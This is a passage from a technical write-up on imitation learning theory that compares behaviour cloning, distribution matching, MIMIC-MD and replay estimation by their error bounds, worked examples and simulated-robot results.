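The imitation gap of a matching learner is at most about twice the error in the frequencies it tries to match. Plain matching has to estimate a full probability distribution at each step, with an error of up to $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$. MIMIC-MD has to estimate only the remainder. If the remainder's total probability at step $h$ is $m_h$, the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives an error of at most

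$$\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{u_h(s)}{N}}\le\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|\,m_h}{N}},$$

where $u_h(s)$ is the true probability of being in $s$ after meeting an unknown state.

The expected chance of meeting an unknown state at any one step is at most of order $|\mathcal S|/N$, so the chance of having met one by step $h$ is at most of order $|\mathcal S|h/N$. Putting this in place of $m_h$ gives an error of order $|\mathcal S|\sqrt h/N$ at step $h$. Summing over the episode gives

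$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|\mathcal S|\sqrt h}{N}\ \lesssim\ \frac{|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}}{N}.$$

One factor of $1/\sqrt N$ comes from estimating frequencies, and the other from having so little left to estimate.

Suppose a task has 100 states, the expert is equally likely to be in any of them at each step, and there are 1,000 recordings. After training on 500 of the recordings, the learner has a 0.0066 probability of meeting an unknown state at a given step and a 0.064 probability of having met one by the tenth step. The bound on the error at the tenth step is $\sqrt{100\times0.064/500}\approx0.11$. Plain matching with all 1,000 recordings has a bound of 0.32 at every step.

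With only two states, the loss is smaller still, at most of order $H\log H/N$. If the learner has never seen one of the two states, that state is probably rare, so the other has nearly all the probability and the learner has little room for error. With three states, the learner can't infer from one unseen state how the remaining probability is split between the other two.

### Replay estimation

In most tasks, the states can't be listed in a table, and on a robot with continuous joint angles, no state recurs exactly. Swamy and colleagues developed replay estimation for such tasks. The learner trains a cloned policy on half the recordings and runs it many times in a simulator. Random transitions differ between runs, so averaging over the runs smooths out the chance outcomes in the original recordings.

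Suppose one recording visits state X and then Y, and another visits Y and then X. Together, they show the expert's action in both states at both steps. If the environment allows it, the replays will also include X followed by X, and Y followed by Y. Neither recording contains these paths, but the replays produce them in the same proportions as the expert would.

The replays are reliable only as long as the cloned policy acts like the expert. A membership function $M_h(s)$, between 0 and 1, therefore says how well the expert's action is known in state $s$ at step $h$. Multiplying these values along an episode gives the prefix weight

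$$w_h=\prod_{t=1}^{h}M_t(s_t).$$

The new target combines replays and recordings:

$$\tilde d_h(s,a)=\underset{\text{replays}}{\text{average}}\big[w_h\,\mathbf 1\{(s_h,a_h)=(s,a)\}\big]+\underset{\mathcal D_2}{\text{average}}\big[(1-w_h)\,\mathbf 1\{(s_h,a_h)=(s,a)\}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the episode is at that pair and 0 otherwise. Any matching method can use $\tilde d$ instead of the raw frequencies.

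The weight has to cover the whole prefix, meaning every step up to and including the current one. Suppose the expert's action is known at the first and third steps of an episode but not at the second. The cloned policy may choose a different action from the expert at the second step, so it may reach the third step's state more or less often than the expert does, even though it takes the expert's action there. The prefix weights for the three steps are 1, 0 and 0, so the replay is used only at the first step.

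The choice of $M$ moves the method between its two parents. If $M$ is 0 everywhere, the target is the recorded frequencies and the method is plain matching. If $M$ is 1 everywhere, the target is the cloned policy's own frequencies, including those that result from its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues' bound on the loss has a term for each danger. With unlimited replays, and leaving out logarithms and a smaller term, it is

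$$H\sum_h\mathbb E\big[M_h(s_h)\,\mathrm{TV}_h(s_h)\big]+H\sqrt{\frac{\log F}{N}\sum_h\mathbb E\big[1-M_h(s_h)\big]}.$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}_h(s)$ is the total variation distance between the expert's and the cloned policy's action probabilities, the expectations are over the expert's episodes, and $F$ measures the size of the discriminator class. The first term accounts for the error from using the cloned policy where it is wrong, and the second for the error from using raw frequencies instead.

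For a task with few states and a deterministic expert, setting $M$ to 1 in recorded states and 0 elsewhere makes the first term zero. The sum in the second term is then at most of order $H|\mathcal S|/N$, and $\log F$ is of order $|\mathcal S|$. The bound becomes $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$, which matches the bound for MIMIC-MD.

### Constraint or smoothing

The four-step task on which plain matching prefers a wrong action shows how the two methods differ. With 100 recordings, the agent starts in state 2 one time in ten, and the learner should reset there.

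MIMIC-MD allows only policies that take the expert's recorded actions in the states visited in $\mathcal D_1$. In 99.5% of cases, at least one of the 50 recordings in $\mathcal D_1$ starts in state 2, so no allowed policy can stay there, however uneven the later frequencies are. In the other cases, the learner fits the noise in $\mathcal D_2$ and may still stay. Always staying loses 0.05 per later step, so the average loss from these cases is below 0.0003 per step, compared with 0.016 for plain matching.

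With replay estimation, the learner can still stay, but it has much less incentive to. Swamy and colleagues write that the wrong action becomes "much less likely", and how much less depends on the number of replays. The next table covers the case where the first half of the recordings includes a start in state 2. Its figures are calculated directly for total variation matching with at least four steps.

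| What the learner uses | Average probability of the wrong action in state 2 | Average loss per later step |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 recordings | 32% | 0.016 |
| 100 replays | 32% | 0.016 |
| 10,000 replays | 4% | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 replays | 0.4% | 0.0002 |
| MIMIC-MD's constraint | 0 | 0 |

A hundred replays are as noisy as a hundred recordings, so using them doesn't help here. More replays make the error smaller but barely less common. In about half of all sets of a million replays, state 2 still comes up more than half the time, and the learner then stays slightly too often. The target equals the expert's true frequencies only in the limit of infinitely many replays, and the learner must then reset every time, by the uniqueness theorem.

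If some states are unknown, part of the target still comes from raw recordings, and an unconstrained learner may take a wrong action in a known state to match the noise in those recordings. The expected loss from such errors is within the bound, but guaranteeing that the learner never contradicts a recorded action requires the constraint as well as the smoother target.

### Rates

The next table compares worst-case losses for a deterministic expert, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last two columns apply the formulas to a task with 20 states, 100 steps and a maximum total reward of 100.

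| Method or limit | Needs besides recordings | Expected loss | 10,000 recordings | 1,000,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Nothing | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert H^2/N$ | 20 | 0.2 |
| Total variation matching | Dynamics or simulator | $H\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert/N}$ | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| MIMIC-MD | Dynamics | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert H^{3/2}/N$ | 2 | 0.02 |
| Replay estimation | Simulator, unlimited replays | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert H^{3/2}/N$ | 2 | 0.02 |
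| Lower bound without the environment | – | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert H^2/N$ | 20 | 0.2 |
| Lower bound with known dynamics | – | $\max\{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert H,\ H^{3/2}\}/N$ | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The repaired methods have a bound $\sqrt H$ times smaller than cloning's, or ten times smaller in this task, regardless of the number of recordings. Their advantage over matching grows with the number of recordings. Below about $|\mathcal S|H$ recordings (2,000 here), matching's bound is smaller than this one, but it also applies to the repaired methods.

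Swamy and colleagues state the relation in a form that also applies to larger tasks. If the learner can estimate the cloned policy's parameters accurately enough, the bound for replay estimation is the bound for matching times $\sqrt{C/H}$, where $C$ is the bound for cloning. With a million recordings, this is $0.45\times\sqrt{0.2/100}\approx0.02$.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that the power $3/2$ is not an artefact of the proof by constructing a task in which the choice of action matters in only one state. The agent is in that state with probability about $1/N$ at each step, so the recordings miss a constant fraction of the expert's choices there. Each missed choice changes the later reward by about $1/N$ per step, in a direction the learner cannot predict. These errors partly cancel, so they add up to about $\sqrt h/N$ after $h$ steps, instead of $h/N$, and to $H^{3/2}/N$ over the whole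 episode. In cloning's worst case, every wrong guess lowers the reward, so nothing cancels and the total is $H^2/N$.

That proof uses only three states, so it doesn't show that the loss must grow as $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}$ when there are many states. The two known lower bounds leave a tenfold gap in the example.

The construction also relies on an expert whose choices are unrelated to the reward. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, another algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues reduces the loss on this task to about $H/N$. It mixes two policies that both copy the known actions, one that reaches a chosen state as often as possible and one that reaches it as rarely as possible. Rajaraman and colleagues do not know whether a single policy can do this for all states at once. Such a policy would remove compounding errors altogether.

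### Why not pick the better of the two policies?

Training one policy by each method and keeping the better one does not work in general, although it would be simpler. Swamy and colleagues' coin toss between a task that is hard for cloning and one that is hard for matching is a counterexample. If the toss happens at the start of each episode, the cloned policy fails in one half of the episodes and the matched policy in the other, so either choice keeps one of the faults. MIMIC-MD, unlike a choice between two finished policies, can copy the expert in one state and plan in the next.

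The learner also has no good way to choose between the policies, because it never observes the reward. Choosing the policy with the lower matching error would give the wrong one in the four-step example. The learner could instead choose the policy that better predicts the recorded actions, which would correctly select cloning in that example. But it would also select cloning in tasks where one unrecorded state ends the episode's rewards, and cloning can do badly in those tasks.

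### Tests on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested replay estimation on walking and hopping robots in PyBullet, a physics simulator. Episodes lasted about 1,000 steps, and the learners had at most 20 demonstrations and 100 replays. The baseline was a version of GAIL with a different measure of closeness and better optimisers, and it did much better than the original GAIL.

They tried four membership functions for deciding how far to trust the cloned policy. The ideal one compares the policy's action with the expert's, which is possible only in experiments where the expert is available. The second uses another network, trained to imitate the cloned policy on recorded states, and measures where the two disagree. The last two use several cloned policies trained from different starting points and measure either the variance or the largest disagreement among their actions. The largest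 disagreement tracked the ideal function best, and they used it for most of the tests.

With twelve demonstrations on a nearly deterministic task, all four versions performed almost as well as the expert, while plain matching made little progress. Swamy and colleagues suggest that random starting positions alone created enough noise for the replays to remove. When the walking task included random disturbances at every step, replay estimation again matched the expert's performance, but plain matching did not. When they instead perturbed the robot's starting velocity very slightly, both replay estimation and plain matching beat cloning.

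A later version of the paper replaced the plots for the noisy tasks, after more tuning of plain matching and bug fixes to replay estimation. Plain matching scored higher than before and replay estimation lower, though the paper reports that replay estimation is still significantly better. The changes show that the size of the advantage depends on how much work goes into each method.

The results support smoothing the target. But they measure reward, so they don't show whether plain matching took wrong actions in states like the recorded ones, which is the fault the theory describes. Using a hundred replays instead of twelve demonstrations can cut sampling noise by a factor of about three at most, so more replays would have made the test more informative.

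### Adding a cloning term

A popular and much simpler fix is to add the cloning loss to the matching objective. In their 2026 paper on pretraining, Xu and colleagues note that such methods generally lack guarantees. A small weight on the cloning loss breaks ties, but in the four-step example the weight has to grow with the episode's length.

A penalty for departing from the cloned policy can be stronger. Zhou and colleagues measure the departure by the KL divergence of the learner's policy from the cloned one, averaged over the states the learner visits. If the cloned policy is a table that gives "stay" a probability of exactly zero, the divergence is infinite for any learner that ever stays. Any positive weight on the penalty then forces the learner to reset, just as MIMIC-MD's constraint does. But in unrecorded states, the cloned policy must give every action some probability. If it gives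 all the probability to one guessed action, the penalty forces the learner to take that action even if it is wrong.

A neural network never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty is finite. Take the four-step example again, with 53 of 100 recordings in state 2, and suppose that the cloned network resets there with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Adding the penalty with weight $\tau$ to total variation matching gives approximately

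$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}-\frac{H-3}{\tau}$$

for the probability $p$ of resetting, which never falls below 0.4. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\tau=1$, the learner is wrong 0.3% of the time in a four-step task. In a ten-step task it is wrong 52% of the time, and with more steps the penalty has no effect. A soft penalty therefore has the same weakness as a cloning term: one has to increase its weight as episodes get longer.

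Zhou and colleagues' $1/N$ rate applies to the penalised objective, and they state that it does not directly imply the same rate for the ordinary imitation gap.

Xu and colleagues' own method, CoPT-AIL, uses cloning only to initialise adversarial training. The cloned policy is the initial policy, and the logarithm of its action probabilities is the initial reward. With this reward, an untrained discriminator no longer moves the learner away from the cloned policy in the first rounds. Xu and colleagues prove that if the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, using the log-probabilities of the expert's actions as the reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

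On eight simulated control tasks, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods, and on four of them it came close to the expert with far less practice. After pretraining, however, its discriminator trains on the recorded frequencies as usual, so the method optimizes the same objective faster but keeps that objective's faults. Its bound still includes a term of order $H\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/N}$ that further training cannot reduce.

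### Learning the environment

Model-based methods learn the transition probabilities through practice, and a learner needs those same probabilities for replays. But a learned model corrects the frequencies only if the algorithm uses it to re-estimate them. Li and colleagues' MB-AIL keeps a set of models that fit its experience well. In each round, it picks the policy and model that together give the highest predicted reward and follows that policy. It then updates the reward by comparing its own episodes with the average over the recordings, which still contains the same chance errors as before.

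Their bound on the number of recordings is proportional to the variance of the expert's total reward, so it is small when the environment and the expert are both nearly deterministic. It doesn't help in the four-step example, because the expert earns either the maximum total reward or zero with equal probability, which gives the largest variance possible for a reward between those limits.

*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner can safely reuse its recent practice episodes when updating the reward. However, it assumes infinitely many expert recordings, so its guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by limited expert data.

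MB-TAIL, a 2023 method included in Li and colleagues' survey of earlier results, reaches the better rate without knowing the dynamics in advance. For a loss of $\varepsilon$, it needs about $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ recordings of a deterministic expert, the same as MIMIC-MD, plus about $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ practice episodes. In the task with 20 states and 100 steps, with two actions and a loss of 2, that means 10,000 recordings and 200 million practice episodes, up to constants and logarithms.

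### What the repairs require

Simulator errors, which are unavoidable, do less harm to the repaired methods than one might expect. Suppose that in the four-step example resetting leads to state 2 half the time in reality, but only 47% of the time in the simulator. A plain matching learner that practises in the simulator reaches state 2 too rarely, and compensates by staying there 57% of the time at the first step. More recordings do not help, because the error is in the simulator. Replays come from the same simulator as the learner's own practice, so where the expert's actions are known, both sides of the comparison share the error and resetting remains the best choice. For MIMIC-MD, the 2020 paper notes that approximate transition probabilities have the same effect as an approximate solution, adding a corresponding amount to the loss.

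The requirement of a nearly deterministic expert is harder to relax, because if the expert randomises, a single visit to a state is not enough to determine what to do there. If an expert slips one time in a hundred, some slips will be recorded, and where a slip is the only recorded action in a state, MIMIC-MD would always repeat it. For experts who randomise, the 2020 paper gives no better bound when the dynamics are known than when they are unknown.

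Replay estimation also depends on its test of which states count as known. The prefix weight is a product of $M$ over the steps so far, so in long episodes even slight doubt at each step shrinks it towards zero. If $M$ is 0.9 at every step, the weight is 0.35 after ten steps and almost zero after a hundred, when the replays contribute almost nothing to the estimate. In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues therefore replaced the product with a weight based on the average disagreement so far. This weight is more stable, but it is not the version they analysed.

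In theory, the learner can treat a state as known when the cloned policy prefers its chosen action by a clear margin. This is safe only if the learner has recovered the expert's underlying parameters, and a policy can predict every recorded action correctly without recovering them. For example, if all recorded situations differ in only one feature, the learner can't tell from the recordings how the expert weighs the others. The practical versions have one setting for where trust begins to fall and another for how steeply it falls, and someone has to tune both by hand for each task.
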